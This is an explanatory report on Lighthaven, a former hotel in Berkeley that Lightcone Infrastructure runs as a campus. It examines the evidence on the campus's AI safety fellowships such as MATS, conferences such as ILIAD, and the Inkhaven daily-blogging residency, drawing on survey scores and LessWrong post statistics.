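# AI safety programs, workshops and residencies at the Lighthaven campus in Berkeley

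## What Lighthaven is and how it brings researchers together

Lighthaven is a campus of about 30,000 square feet on the grounds of a former hotel in Berkeley, California. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure runs it and rents it out for conferences, retreats, fellowships and residencies. Many of these concern AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. This includes alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Other events listed on the campus website, as copied in March 2026 by Longterm Wiki's *Lighthaven Campus*, include a camp where high-school students learn applied rationality, a conference on the study of progress and eight weeks of longevity science.

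Lightcone, led by Oliver Habryka, grew out of the team behind LessWrong. It now also runs a platform for donors, which Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes as a way to share the cost of grants and the work of vetting them. LessWrong, where the biggest single topic is AI and its long-term effects, is the central online forum of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who want to reason better, many of them worried about AI. Kleske's critical primer *Rationalists* (2026) traces the community to internet forums of the early 2000s. Early members had read psychologists' work on systematic errors in human judgement, and they thought probability theory and decision theory could train people out of these errors. The founding figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, started a mailing list on superintelligence in 2001, so the community has worried about AI more or less from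 the start.

Kleske thinks the community has had a large and mostly unhealthy influence on the companies that build AI, while Habryka thinks the influence is large but probably good on balance. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a Lightcone Infrastructure fundraising post from November 2024, he wrote that LessWrong's ideas had clearly influenced leaders at no fewer than four of the five biggest AI companies. If he and Kleske are even roughly right about the size of the influence, it matters where the people in this community meet.

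### Why Berkeley, and why a hotel

AI safety work probably concentrated in Berkeley because of who was already there. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had settled in the city, and in the early years newcomers had little to read. Habryka estimated in his post that learning alignment from public writing in 2017 would have taken more than 200 hours, if it was possible at all. People learned instead by talking to a few core researchers, mostly around MIRI and Paul Christiano, which was a good reason to move. UC Berkeley also has the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters across the bay in San Francisco, which adds jobs and colleagues. It is hard to say how much each of these contributed.

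According to Habryka, by 2020 many people could get a workable start in the field by spending 20 to 30 hours on the best LessWrong posts. But when Lightcone's staff interviewed users of the forum, they increasingly heard that people had trouble finding collaborators and getting good, detailed feedback on unfinished ideas. New website features could do little about either problem. A year of pandemic lockdown had also just shown everyone what it was like not to meet in person, and in mid-2021 the team began to focus on physical space. Habryka doesn't say how many interviews there were or what share of users named each problem, so the interviews explain the decision but are weak evidence that it was right.

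Lightcone tried an office before it tried a campus. For a year or two it ran a shared workspace in downtown Berkeley, partly with money from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records two grants totalling $4.5 million over two years for work that included the offices and the forum. Lightcone then bought a hotel property for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million on renovating it, with a staff who had until then mostly built websites. On 30 September 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure announced that the campus was open for bookings, and described seven buildings:

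| Building (2023 name) | Bedrooms | Other space |
|---|---|---|
| Atrium | 7 | Common space |
| Bayes House | 9 | Sessions of up to 60 people; gardens for 200 or more |
| Cottage | 4 | None listed |
| Den | 4 | 7 offices or event rooms |
| Extension | Up to 4, which double as small session rooms | A room for 60 people; a gym |
| Farmhouse | None listed | Common space, gardens, an outdoor bar |
| Guesthouse, a block away | 10 | None listed |

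These add up to between 34 and 38 bedrooms, close to the "~40" on the campus website in March 2026. Another version of the announcement, *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*, lists 20 bedrooms in Bayes House, which would bring the total to 45 or more and fit the later figure less well. Several buildings are now named after mathematicians and scientists. *Lighthaven*, a listing on the venue-rental site Peerspace, offers five of them for hire, including Aumann Hall, Cantor Cottage and Darwin Den.

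According to its website, as preserved by Longterm Wiki, Lighthaven has up to about 80 beds in its bedrooms and more than 20 session spaces. Conferences can seat up to 140 people indoors and 500 outdoors, so a large conference there happens mostly in the gardens.

### Who uses the campus

Outside organisers run most events at Lighthaven. They hire the campus, choose the participants and set the program, while Lightcone Infrastructure supplies the buildings and some help with logistics. In its review of 2025, Lightcone said almost all of that year's events were run this way, including MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors.

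Lightcone itself organised only two events in 2025, LessOnline and Inkhaven. LessOnline, an annual festival for bloggers, drew more than 600 people. Inkhaven is a month-long residency whose members must publish a blog post every day.

Counting events is slightly misleading, though, because a weekend conference and a ten-week fellowship each count as one. MATS booked the campus for five months in 2025 and Inkhaven ran through November, so two programs were in residence for about half the year, although Lightcone also hosted an unrelated conference during one of Inkhaven's weekends. Lighthaven's contribution to AI safety research therefore depends largely on a few long programs, and Lightcone rented space to the biggest of them, MATS, rather than running it.

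Lighthaven also hosts people long term. According to the 2023 announcement, "many of our collaborators" worked from the campus daily, alongside Lightcone's own staff. In November 2024 Habryka named six people whom the campus supported permanently: John Wentworth, David Lorell, Adam Scholl, Aysja Johnson, Gene Smith and Ben Korpan. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is one of the better-known writers on LessWrong. The group is small for a property with about 40 bedrooms, but Habryka's plans for the campus depend heavily on its growth.

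### How the place is meant to work

Before working on Lighthaven, Habryka ran the first EA Global, the main conference series of the effective altruism movement, and later led the team that made it an annual event. He complains that ordinary venues leave people nowhere to talk but the hallway. People there usually have to stand, and nothing limits how many can join in, so a good conversation attracts listeners until it has 20 or more people, most of whom can't say much.

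Lighthaven has many nooks, both indoors and in the gardens, designed for conversations of two to six people. A nook becomes uncomfortable at around eight, so groups that outgrow it tend to split without anyone organising it. The nooks also have to give each group some privacy from the next while still letting people find a particular person they are looking for. Habryka credits much of the approach to the architect Christopher Alexander, whose book *A Pattern Language* covers the design of towns, buildings and shared spaces.

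Lodging on campus gives guests more time to talk. At a workshop of 15 to 70 people, the range the campus advertises for retreats, everybody can sleep on site, and an argument that starts at dinner can go on until midnight or resume at breakfast. At a conference of 500, there are beds for only about one guest in six. Any benefit to conversation should therefore be much greater at fellowships and small workshops than at large public events.

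*Public hands*, Thornton's (2026) unfriendly, satirical dispatch for the *Oakland Review of Books*, describes one such evening at Lighthaven, a gathering for people afraid that AI would kill them. The moderator spoke of 500 people, but Thornton counted about 70, on folding chairs under tents and gas heaters. Later, with perhaps 30 left, the moderator asked anyone sceptical of the danger to raise a hand, and had a panelist lead the sceptics to a wood-panelled room with a round couch. Thornton took this as a way of getting doubters out of sight, though the nooks are more or less meant for a few people who disagree to sit down with one of the speakers. A satirical account of one evening can't settle which reading is fairer, but it does show that getting people into a small room doesn't necessarily change their minds.

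There is little evidence that the design works. Habryka's claim that guests talk to each other much more at Lighthaven than at standard venues is based on his own experience and on conversations with organisers, and he gives no count of conversations at Lighthaven or elsewhere. The only number he offers is in the review of 2025, where he openly guesses that about 1 percent of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area that year, or ten, took place during events at Lighthaven. Ten might be plenty if they really were that important, but no one could check the figure.

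### The river and the shore

Habryka wants Lighthaven to do more than host weekend events. His longer-term plan groups people by how long they stay. Some come for a weekend event, others for a fellowship of several weeks or a visiting fellowship of several months, and a few researchers, groups and whole organisations stay for years. Each kind of stay is meant to supply people for the next longer one. Lightcone watches who does well at events and fellowships and invites the best of them to stay on.

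Habryka estimates that a LessWrong reader who becomes an active contributor usually takes three or four years to do so, with a lot of time spent talking to friends in person and learning the ideas. A weekend can start or help that process but can't replace it. Under the plan, a standing population of researchers would give newcomers someone to come back to.

In late 2024 Lightcone Infrastructure was concentrating on weekend events and multi-week programs, and only six people, named above, were there permanently. Habryka also hoped that the campus would one day house an institute worthy of the nickname "FHI of the West", after the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on long-term risks that closed in 2024. He had considered founding it in one big push but decided to let it grow slowly for the time being.

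Inkhaven has since added to the multi-week programs by bringing 41 writers into campus life for a month. But Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 fundraising post reported that MATS, by far the largest source of multi-week fellows, was moving its next summer program to a space of its own. The post covers events, finances and survey scores in detail but gives no new count of permanent residents, and in March 2026 the website advertised retreats, conferences and event space. It seems likely that the number of permanent residents had not grown much, but this is a guess based on the post not mentioning any growth.

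Habryka wrote in 2024 that if Lighthaven works, public writing and research on LessWrong and elsewhere should get better. He said it would take another two or three years to tell, which means sometime between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027.

### What there is to judge it by

Nearly all the available evidence comes from Lightcone or from people who have chosen to use the campus. Lightcone's records show which events took place, how long they lasted and who ran them. This is good evidence of demand for the venue, but not of what the events achieved. Counts of posts and papers are a closer measure of research output, but programs select people who were likely to write anyway, so some of that output would have appeared without the campus. Other estimates start from an organiser's willingness to pay, meaning the highest price at which the organiser would still choose Lighthaven over its next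 best option. These estimates measure the venue's value to the organiser, not whether the event benefits the world.

Participant surveys are the most common kind, and several of them report a net promoter score, or NPS. The organiser asks people how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend the event. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. Answers of 7 or 8 count only towards the total number of respondents. If five out of ten respondents give a 9 or 10, three give a 7 or 8, and two give a 6 or less, the score is 50 minus 20, or 30. Scores range from −100, when everyone answers 6 or below, to 100, when everyone answers 9 or 10.

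LessOnline scored 37 in 2025, based on 360 completed forms. The score is the percentage of respondents who were enthusiasts minus the percentage who were unhappy, so 37 could mean 50 percent enthusiasts and 13 percent unhappy, or 37 percent enthusiasts and nobody unhappy. More than 600 people attended the festival, so at least 240 did not fill in the form.

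## AI safety fellowships, conferences and workshops held on the campus

MATS has used Lighthaven more than any other AI safety program. Its name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. MATS also publishes a lot about itself, including surveys of fellows about the building they worked in, so it is the best source of evidence on whether the campus makes a difference.

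### From application to symposium

Admission takes about three months. For the cohort that begins on 19 January 2027, applicants first sent MATS short written answers and the names of two referees, and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who passed this stage on the empirical track then took one or two standardised tests of research taste and technical skill; the coding test takes three to five hours. Next they applied to "streams", which are research agendas led by one or more mentors. Mentors could interview applicants or set them further tasks before ranking them, and MATS made the final matches from the mentors' and applicants' rankings.

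MATS accepted 15 percent of 429 applicants for Winter 2023–24, its fifth cohort, with rates ranging from 2.6 to 33 percent depending on the mentor. Its staff think that a few exceptional people will account for most of the program's impact, and that mentors' time is the tightest limit on its size. Being this selective makes sense for the program but makes it harder to evaluate, since the people it admits would often have done well elsewhere.

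Fellows then spend 10 to 12 weeks on full-time research, usually on a project they work out with their mentor in the early weeks. They can expect at least an hour a week with the mentor, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who asks what is holding up the project and keeps the mentor informed. MATS asked scholars and mentors in Winter 2023–24 how large a grant they would have accepted in place of the research manager meetings. The median answer was $1,000 among scholars and $3,000 among mentors.

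Halfway through the MATS program, fellows usually hand in a research plan. In Winter 2023–24, the plan had to name a risk from AI, explain how the work might reduce it and set out a project. The program ends with a symposium. That winter, fellows gave 10-minute talks over two days, and an audience from the Bay Area's AI safety community graded each one. MATS had 98 fellows in summer 2025, and its *Summer 2025* web page describes ten spotlight talks and a poster session for all the projects.

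MATS (2026) told applicants in January that about three-quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Because extensions are long, they make up roughly 60 percent of all the time fellows spend in the program. They mostly take place away from Lighthaven. Of the 36 winter scholars accepted for an extension by the time MATS wrote its retrospective, 56 percent were working from an office in London, 11 percent from the FAR Labs office in Berkeley, and the rest remotely. So even a fellow who spent the whole main program at Lighthaven probably did most of their MATS research somewhere else.

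MATS now pays fellows $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for 12 weeks, and provides $24,000 worth of computing, travel, housing, an office, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. The stipend in Winter 2023–24 was $30 an hour, down from $40 the previous summer. Many alumni had said they would have come for less, and the saving paid for about 18 more places.

### Which cohorts worked at Lighthaven

MATS is older than the Lighthaven campus and has since made plans to leave it, so a fellow who did the program in Berkeley may never have worked at Lighthaven.

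| Cohort | Where fellows in Berkeley worked | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First three, from Winter 2021–22 | Other offices | High |
| Summer 2023 | Another office, though some lived in one Lighthaven building | High |
| Winter 2023–24 | Lighthaven, using the full campus | High |
| Summer 2024 | Lighthaven | Fairly high |
| Winter 2025 | Lighthaven | High |
| Summer 2025 | Lighthaven | High |
| Winter 2026 | Probably Lighthaven | Low |
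| Summer 2026 | MATS's own space | Fairly high |
| Autumn 2026 | MATS's own offices | Fairly high |

The record is clearest for the Winter 2023–24 MATS program. MATS wrote in its retrospective that this was its first program to use the full property, and its first to use it as an office as well as for housing. The scholars shared the property with Lightcone's staff and a few independent researchers.

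Turner and Cloud, who mentor a MATS team together, have published a photograph of their summer 2024 team at Lighthaven. The photograph could be from a day's visit, but a February 2026 copy of Lightcone's website lists MATS as a 10-week program with "multiple cohorts per year here".

MATS booked the campus for five months in 2025, about the combined length of the two 10-week programs it was then running each year, so it very likely held both there. Some of the 98 summer fellows were in London, but most fellows usually choose Berkeley, so the campus's beds were probably close to full. That may be one reason MATS decided to move, though this is a guess.

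It is less clear where MATS housed its 2026 cohorts. Lightcone had said that the summer program would be the one to move, which suggests that the winter cohort was still at Lighthaven, but MATS promised winter applicants only "Berkeley & London offices". MATS scheduled the autumn cohort for 28 September to 4 December, again in Berkeley and London. *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, its 2026 home page, called the workplaces in both cities "our offices", so the autumn fellows were probably in MATS's own space too.

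### How much the building mattered

The Winter 2023–24 scholars rated their likelihood of recommending MATS at 9.2 out of 10 on average, with a net promoter score of +74. Of the 63 scholars, 56 filled in the final survey. But they were rating the program as a whole, which paid them, housed them and gave them a mentor. Mentorship was the most valuable element for 38 percent, and half of the others chose their peers.

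The survey also asked about the office, which the median scholar rated a significant portion of the program's value. That was the same rating as mentorship and a higher one than research management, seminars or outside connections. But when MATS compared the answers with alumni's ratings of its earlier offices, Lighthaven wasn't noticeably more important. MATS warned against reading much into this, because the question was about the office relative to the rest of the program, which had probably improved as well, and because many scholars had never worked in an office before. Still, one would expect at least a small difference if the campus were far better than an ordinary office at getting researchers to talk.

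There was no sign of a large increase in new collaborators either. By the end of that winter, the median scholar knew five more people they could approach about a joint project. In a later MATS alumni survey, the median was six for the summer of 2023, when MATS worked elsewhere. Both figures are the scholars' own rough guesses, so the difference isn't good evidence that Lighthaven made things worse.

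Some mentors found the campus a hard place to work. One had to meet scholars on a couch in a public area, without a table, because there weren't enough meeting rooms. Another was less productive there than at Constellation, an AI safety office elsewhere in Berkeley, mostly because of interruptions. A third called it "very comfortable and good for informal interactions; not great for work". MATS said it would have arranged private rooms for the first two mentors if they had spoken up during the program.

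MATS had worried that living and working in a former hotel would feel too informal, but 47 of the in-person scholars thought the balance between cosy and professional was right, while 8 wanted a more professional office and 1 wanted it cosier. On workload, 44 scholars were content with how much they worked and 8 said they had worked too much.

The MATS alumni survey covers 72 people from the first four programs. Of these, 82 percent said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, and 72 percent said the same of mentorship. 63 percent had met a research collaborator through the program. All four programs took place in other offices, before MATS used the full campus. The results are therefore a good reason to bring carefully chosen researchers together for ten weeks, but not a reason to prefer Lighthaven. Only 46 percent of alumni responded, and those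 who had stayed in the field were probably more likely to respond.

MATS's move to its own space allows a better test of how much the campus contributed. The program's average rating had reached 9.4 in the latest cohort MATS had surveyed by January 2026, presumably summer 2025. If later fellows rate the program about as highly and meet as many collaborators, the campus probably added little that another good office couldn't.

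### What MATS alumni have gone on to do

According to MATS's website in late November 2026, 75 percent of pre-2026 alumni were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. MATS also reported more than 215 research publications from the previous four years, with over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of them had at least 59 citations each. In January the figures had been about 160 papers, 7,800 citations and an h-index of 40. The number of papers grew by only about a third while citations more than doubled, so many of the new citations presumably went to work that already existed in January.

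These are impressive totals for a program that started in late 2021, but it is hard to say how much of the work would have happened anyway. When MATS asked the Winter 2023–24 scholars what they would have done without the program, 24 percent expected to do alignment research on their own, 13 percent expected to do it with another mentor, and 21 percent expected to do unrelated work at a technology company. In the alumni survey, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have existed without MATS, though "possibly" is weak evidence that the program made the difference.

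Lighthaven's share is even harder to work out because the totals also include cohorts that didn't use the campus, fellows in London, remote fellows and research from the extensions.

### Conferences

ILIAD, a conference on the mathematical theory of alignment, has been held at Lighthaven three years in a row. The first, planned for more than 100 researchers, was scheduled for 28 August to 3 September 2024. Its topics included agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to have goals and act on them, and singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. Much of this work is far from what AI companies do day to day, so these researchers probably benefit more than most from a week with a hundred people who can follow the details.

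Much of ILIAD's program is an "unconference", in which participants propose and lead their own sessions. This suits Lighthaven, where many small groups can meet at once. For its second conference, on 25–29 August 2025, ILIAD also planned peer-reviewed proceedings and featured talks on provisionally accepted papers. The conference was due to start three days after that summer's MATS symposium.

The third was due to run from 3 to 7 August 2026, with 150 to 200 people, according to ILIAD's *Announcing*. Tickets were free each year, and people could apply for help with travel or lodging. These attendance figures are the organisers' plans, made months ahead, so actual attendance may have differed somewhat.

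Some of the same people turn up at different events. Three of the eleven speakers confirmed for the first ILIAD (Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and Vanessa Kosoy) had been MATS mentors the previous winter, and a fourth, John Wentworth, was one of Lighthaven's permanent researchers. Alignment theory is a small field, though, so these four might well have met wherever the conference was held.

Eleos ConCon was about whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that works on AI welfare, organised it, and Lightcone Infrastructure names the philosophers David Chalmers, Jeff Sebo and Rob Long among the participants. The conference had taken place by February 2026, but Lightcone's description doesn't include the date or attendance. Lightcone also lists a conference meant to get researchers, journalists and policy people with different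 views on AI to talk to each other.

EAGxBerkeley 2024 had an even broader scope. EAGx events are locally organised conferences for the effective altruism movement, which also works on problems such as global poverty and animal welfare. There is little public information about this one. The Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for technical research, lists the event's announcement under its Lighthaven tag, with no attendance figure. Big conferences like this can be useful to new AI safety researchers. The Winter 2023–24 MATS scholars rated EA Global: Bay Area, which many of them chose to attend, highest among networking events.

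### Small workshops and a shared dinner

Private events leave few public records. A research group that books rooms for a three-day retreat need not publish an agenda or guest list, and may have good reasons not to. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* reports more than 35 programs and large events in a single year, a total that presumably leaves out many of the smallest gatherings.

For some of these events, the surviving record is praise on Lightcone's own sales pages. Shao Wei of the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute, wrote that the atmosphere helped participants think creatively and solve problems, and praised the markers and fluffy slippers. In *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*, Caitlin Elizondo of the Centre for Effective Altruism praised the layout and supplies. Neither comment includes a date, a number of participants or a result, and venues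 choose favorable comments for their advertising.

The small sessions inside MATS are better documented. During the winter program at Lighthaven, MATS hosted 12 seminars with guest speakers, along with workshops on topics such as turning a vague research idea into a concrete one and avoiding burnout. Scholars rated the seminars 6.8 out of 10 on average, where 1 meant not worth attending and 10 meant the seminar had significantly changed their research interests or priorities. About a third of the ratings were for seminars that exceeded expectations, and 23 percent were for ones that fell short. Most scholars thought seminars and workshops contributed only a small part of the program's value.

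Lighthaven has also brought separate groups together. In 2025 AI for Animals, a conference on AI and animal welfare, invited its attendees to a pre-conference dinner on the campus. AI for Animals' *Dinner at Lighthaven* advertised the presence of MATS fellows as one of the attractions. Tickets cost $33, dinner was at seven, and the event ended at ten. The registration page listed 12 people as going, but the organisers sold tickets through a separate link, so the real number was probably higher.

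Such a dinner is easy to arrange when the fellows are already on campus, but they can outnumber the guests they are meant to meet. MATS held a regular dinner for its scholars and the researchers at Constellation. After it moved the dinner from its own office to Constellation's, the scholars' rating rose by about a point. MATS thought this was mainly because the scholars outnumbered the researchers by less than before.

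## The Inkhaven writing residency

In *The Inkhaven Residency* (2025), Ben Pace, a member of Lightcone's staff, announced a program in which every resident would publish a blog post on each of the 30 days of November. Each post has to be at least 500 words long, and Lightcone asks anyone who misses a day to leave. It bothered Pace that some fellowships of a month or more produced little writing. He thought their participants would have contributed far more by just blogging regularly about their ideas.

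Inkhaven is a general writing program. Residents can write about whatever they like, and Lightcone doesn't expect them to post on LessWrong, though some do.

Pace took the idea partly from NaNoWriMo, an annual challenge to write a novel in November. He also quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's claim that new bloggers who post every day nearly always have some success. But Alexander was describing people who had kept up daily blogging on their own, which takes unusual motivation. Residents who post daily because they would otherwise have to leave may not have it. Before the first cohort, Alexander told his readers that he had no idea whether the effect would last.

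When Pace announced the second cohort, he reported that 30 of the first 41 residents were still sharing new posts in the Inkhaven chat group, averaging about one a week. This is fairly encouraging, but he didn't say how often these residents had posted before they came, so it is hard to tell how much of this posting was new.

### How the month works

Lightcone chooses residents mostly on their writing. About 80 percent of the decision for the first cohort depended on one answer in the application form, where applicants linked to one to five of their best pieces.

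Residents then organise most of their own time. Everyone meets at lunch and again at dinner, and residents can join feedback circles for their drafts. In the first cohort, some also had coaches, and more than 20 established writers visited to teach classes or comment on people's work. Besides Alexander, who critiqued essays in front of a group, these included the essayist Gwern and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered questions, and the video essayist CJ the X gave a midnight talk on objectivity in art.

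The coaching didn't go very well. Pace tried to coach residents while also running much of the program, which he later called a mistake. One resident put off thinking about their goals because they expected a coaching session for that, but nobody ever scheduled it. They wrote well over half their posts just to have something to publish, and guessed they could have got at least ten times as much out of the month. Pace also regretted not making better use of the visiting writers. The blogger Dynomight stayed only four days, but was the second most often named when residents listed the visitors who had helped them.

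The fee for the first cohort was $2,000 without housing, $3,500 with housing, and $4,700 with housing and meals. About half of the residents received financial aid. MATS, by contrast, pays its fellows. A commenter on Pace's announcement worried that charging would favour writers who were financially secure, and pointed out that startup incubators that charge founders tend to be much worse than those that invest in them. Pace agreed that the fee selected somewhat for wealth, but he thought it was healthy for the people who use a service to pay for it, because the organisers then find out quickly whether it is any good.

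The same commenter suggested that Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, might pay for one to three residents at $5,000 or more each. Pace liked the idea and added a question to the application form about whether Lightcone could show applications to sponsors. Lightcone later reported that fees and sponsorship together had very nearly covered staff time and use of the campus.

### Three cohorts

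The first cohort ran in November 2025, and all 41 residents finished, with one technical exception. On the last day, a resident who wanted to experiment with breaking the rules published a post of about 300 words, which was too short to count. The residents therefore wrote 1,229 of the 1,230 required posts, and Pace ignores the missing one. Some residents wrote far more than required. Michael Dickens, who already had an established blog, once published ten posts in a day.

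The second cohort ran from 1 to 30 April 2026. Alexander was an advisor again but missed the first half of the month because of a trip, and made up for it with fifteen pieces of advice in *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice* (2026). Many residents felt socially isolated and, at the end, still didn't feel they knew each other well enough.

In *Inkhaven 3*, Vishal Prasad (2026) announced a third cohort for 10 November to 11 December 2026. Prasad had been a resident in both earlier cohorts. When he heard that Pace was leaning against a third, he went to Lightcone to argue for one, and ten days later he was running it. He expected 40 residents, ten fewer than in April, which puts the second cohort at about 50. To deal with the isolation, he planned to schedule social and literary events every day and do more to keep residents together on campus. He also wanted more ambitious writing,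 and hoped to get it mainly by choosing a smaller group from a larger pool of applicants.

As of early December 2026, the third cohort is very probably in its last week or so, though Prasad wrote before it started and his numbers are plans. *Lorxus Does Budget Inkhaven For a Third Time* (Lorxus, 2026) is indirect evidence that it went ahead. Lorxus, a blogger who does a cheap, unofficial version of the challenge whenever a cohort is running, was publishing posts labelled "inkhaven 3" in late November.

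### How much of it is about AI safety

AI safety seems to be a fairly small part of residents' writing. Pace listed 19 kinds of writing that the first cohort produced, including "AI alignment blogging", history, economics, mathematics, romance, health advice and fictional parody, but he didn't count the posts in each category. On the last day, Prasad, who had read about 80 percent of everything the cohort published, posted 22 short pieces in the styles of 22 different residents. *Inkhaven 30 days 30 memories* (2025), another resident's post, is a collection of things that happened during the month.

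Several people who work on AI safety wrote at Inkhaven. Prasad's list of writers whose good LessWrong posts came out of the residency includes the alignment researchers John Wentworth, who already worked from the campus, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso. However, alignment researchers don't always blog about alignment, so their attendance is only weak evidence of what the posts were about.

Lighthaven has also hosted a program with nearly the same rule as Inkhaven but a much more direct focus on AI risk. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* (2026), which draws on two visits, describes a month-long bootcamp for makers of short videos that nearly 60 people attended in July 2026. They lived on the campus rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. MIRI paid part of the cost.

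Even there, the organisers worked hard to persuade people that they didn't have to post about AI. One participant's video correcting false claims about data centres' water use got more than 6 million views, but the most-viewed video in the program's feed was a joke about a woman texting her ex-boyfriend. MIRI helped fund that program, and it still produced a lot of material on other subjects. Inkhaven was never meant to be about AI, so one should expect at least as much from it.

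### What the first residents thought

At the end of the first cohort, Pace asked residents to fill in a long feedback form, and 36 of the 41 had responded by the time he published the results. They gave the format of thirty posts in thirty days a mean score of 6.4 and a median of 7. About as many residents had come to think better of the format as had come to think worse of it. Pace had more or less expected everyone to say that it was great and much better than they had thought it would be.

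They liked the residency as a whole better than its format, and most wanted to come back. Pace wrote that its net promoter score was a little higher than those of 2025's festivals, and compared it with these events:

| Event | Average rating | NPS |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity & Survival Summit 2021 | Not given | 65 |
| Palmcone 2022 | Not given | 52 |
| LessOnline 2024 | 8.7 | 58 |
| Manifest 2024 | 8.7 | 68 |
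| Progress Studies 2024 | Not given | 63 |
| Manifest 2025 | 8.2 | 33 |
| LessOnline 2025 | 8.5 | 37 |

Manifest is a festival about forecasting and prediction markets. The first two events took place before Lighthaven opened for bookings.

Small differences in NPS don't mean much here. LessOnline's score fell by 21 points between 2024 and 2025, while its average rating fell by only 0.2. About a fifth of the guests giving an 8 instead of a 9 would have been enough to produce both changes. Inkhaven's score is based on 36 forms, so one resident giving a 9 instead of an 8 would have raised it by almost 3 points.

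Still, as Pace says, it is impressive that a month of hard work leaves people almost as enthusiastic as a festival weekend does. Self-selection probably explains part of this. A commenter on the announcement of the second cohort argued that people who expected to fail or dislike the program wouldn't have gone. On this view, the good results mostly show that potential residents can predict quite well whether Inkhaven will suit them.

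Pace asked for the best thing about the month and sorted 19 answers under writing, often specifically the deadlines, and 16 under the other people. Only 4 were about feedback and advice. This fits another commenter's prediction, made before the program began, that more than 70 percent of the value would come from the general environment and perhaps peers, rather than the mentors.

A third commenter had predicted that daily posting would help people who already had many ideas but wouldn't do much to develop new ones. Residents reported fairly strong growth in most of the areas Pace asked about, except idea generation and articulation. One resident told him that they already had plenty of ideas and had come to write them up. So Inkhaven may work better for publishing existing ideas than for the slow thinking that research often needs.

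The most serious complaints were about the lack of time for longer work. One resident got stuck writing a single post of 600 to 1,200 words each day. Another didn't publish most of the posts they had wanted to write on difficult subjects, because there was no time to be careful. A third admitted to publishing "a lot of garbage filler". Ten days in, Pace asked in *8 Questions for the Future of Inkhaven* (2025) whether daily was the right frequency. He later proposed "Weekhaven", in which people would write one 3,500-word post a week. But he was afraid to change the basic structure, because one post a day is so simple that everybody knows whether they have succeeded.

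Many residents were exhausted by the end, and some blamed evenings that lasted until 1 a.m. more than the writing. Pace said he would probably move the deadline to earlier in the day. Even so, when he asked residents whether the program should have pressured them more, they tended to want more pressure to do everything, including getting feedback and building up a stock of drafts. He guessed they imagined this would take the place of wasted time rather than writing time.

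Six of the answers about the worst thing concerned the venue. Several people were cold in their rooms or in the shared spaces at night, and one disliked the fake plants. Another thought Lighthaven was an excellent place for a conference but had "plenty of annoyances" as a home and wasn't a great workplace for a month-long sprint. Some of the MATS mentors said similar things about working there.

The residents also had to leave the campus for a weekend because Lightcone had rented it to an AI welfare conference, presumably Eleos ConCon. Pace took everyone who was willing to go to the Center for Applied Rationality's venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. Many of them told him it felt like two weeks of bonding in two days. One resident who didn't go said getting kicked out was "pretty negative", and one who did go got a sore neck from working without a proper desk. Pace decided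 he would do the trip again, but earlier in the month and with better arrangements for people who wanted to keep their rooms.

Some of the best bonding of the month happened on a trip away from Lighthaven. The residents had already lived together for a while by then, which must have helped, and a trip is exciting partly because it is a change. But the bonding there suggests that putting a group in one smaller place, with nowhere else to go, can do much of what the campus was designed to do.

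### What the post counts show

LessWrong published 748 posts in November 2025, during the first cohort, and Inkhaven authors wrote about 212 of them, or 28 percent. Those posts averaged 50 karma, while the rest averaged 27.8. Karma is a post's score from readers' votes, and votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. Inkhaven authors also wrote 11 of the month's top 20 posts by karma.

Lightcone concluded that an Inkhaven post was about twice as likely as a non-Inkhaven post to reach the top 20. The figures actually imply about three times:

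- 11 of 212 Inkhaven posts made the top 20, or 5.2 percent.
- 9 of the other 536 posts did, or 1.7 percent.

Lightcone probably got its figure by dividing Inkhaven's share of the top 20 (55 percent) by its share of all posts (28 percent). The result is about two, but it compares Inkhaven posts with a site-wide average that includes them.

Part of this gap is probably due to selection, because Inkhaven chose people who were already good at writing for LessWrong. Pace wrote in the announcement that having a post or two with more than 100 karma was a good sign that someone should apply. Posts by such writers would probably have beaten the site's average in any month. A fairer test would compare each author's karma at Inkhaven with their karma before it, but Lightcone didn't report this.

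Residents also chose which posts to put on LessWrong, and presumably tended to pick those its readers would like. They wrote about 1,230 required posts between them, so even if they had written all 212 LessWrong posts, these would be only about 17 percent of their output. Other people very likely wrote some of the 212, which would make the true share lower. According to *Metric haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong*, which appeared just after the residency ended, the 21 people with an official role who drove the increase in posts included coaches and visiting writers as well as residents. LessWrong's own team wrote 21 percent of the Inkhaven words on the site. Most residents published mainly on Substack, a blogging platform.

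Residents and staff could also vote on posts by people they knew in person, and some of the staff and visitors presumably had strong votes. There is no sign that anyone organised this, but people are more likely to read and like a post when they know the author. A few such votes would make a difference on a site where the median post by a non-participant got 13 karma that month.

That median had been 16 before Inkhaven. It may have fallen because the new posts took some of readers' limited attention. If so, part of the gap between the two groups came from non-participants' posts doing worse. A few big hits can also raise the mean well above the median. Non-participants had a mean of 27.8 but a median of 13, so the mean of 50 for Inkhaven doesn't show that the typical Inkhaven post did well.

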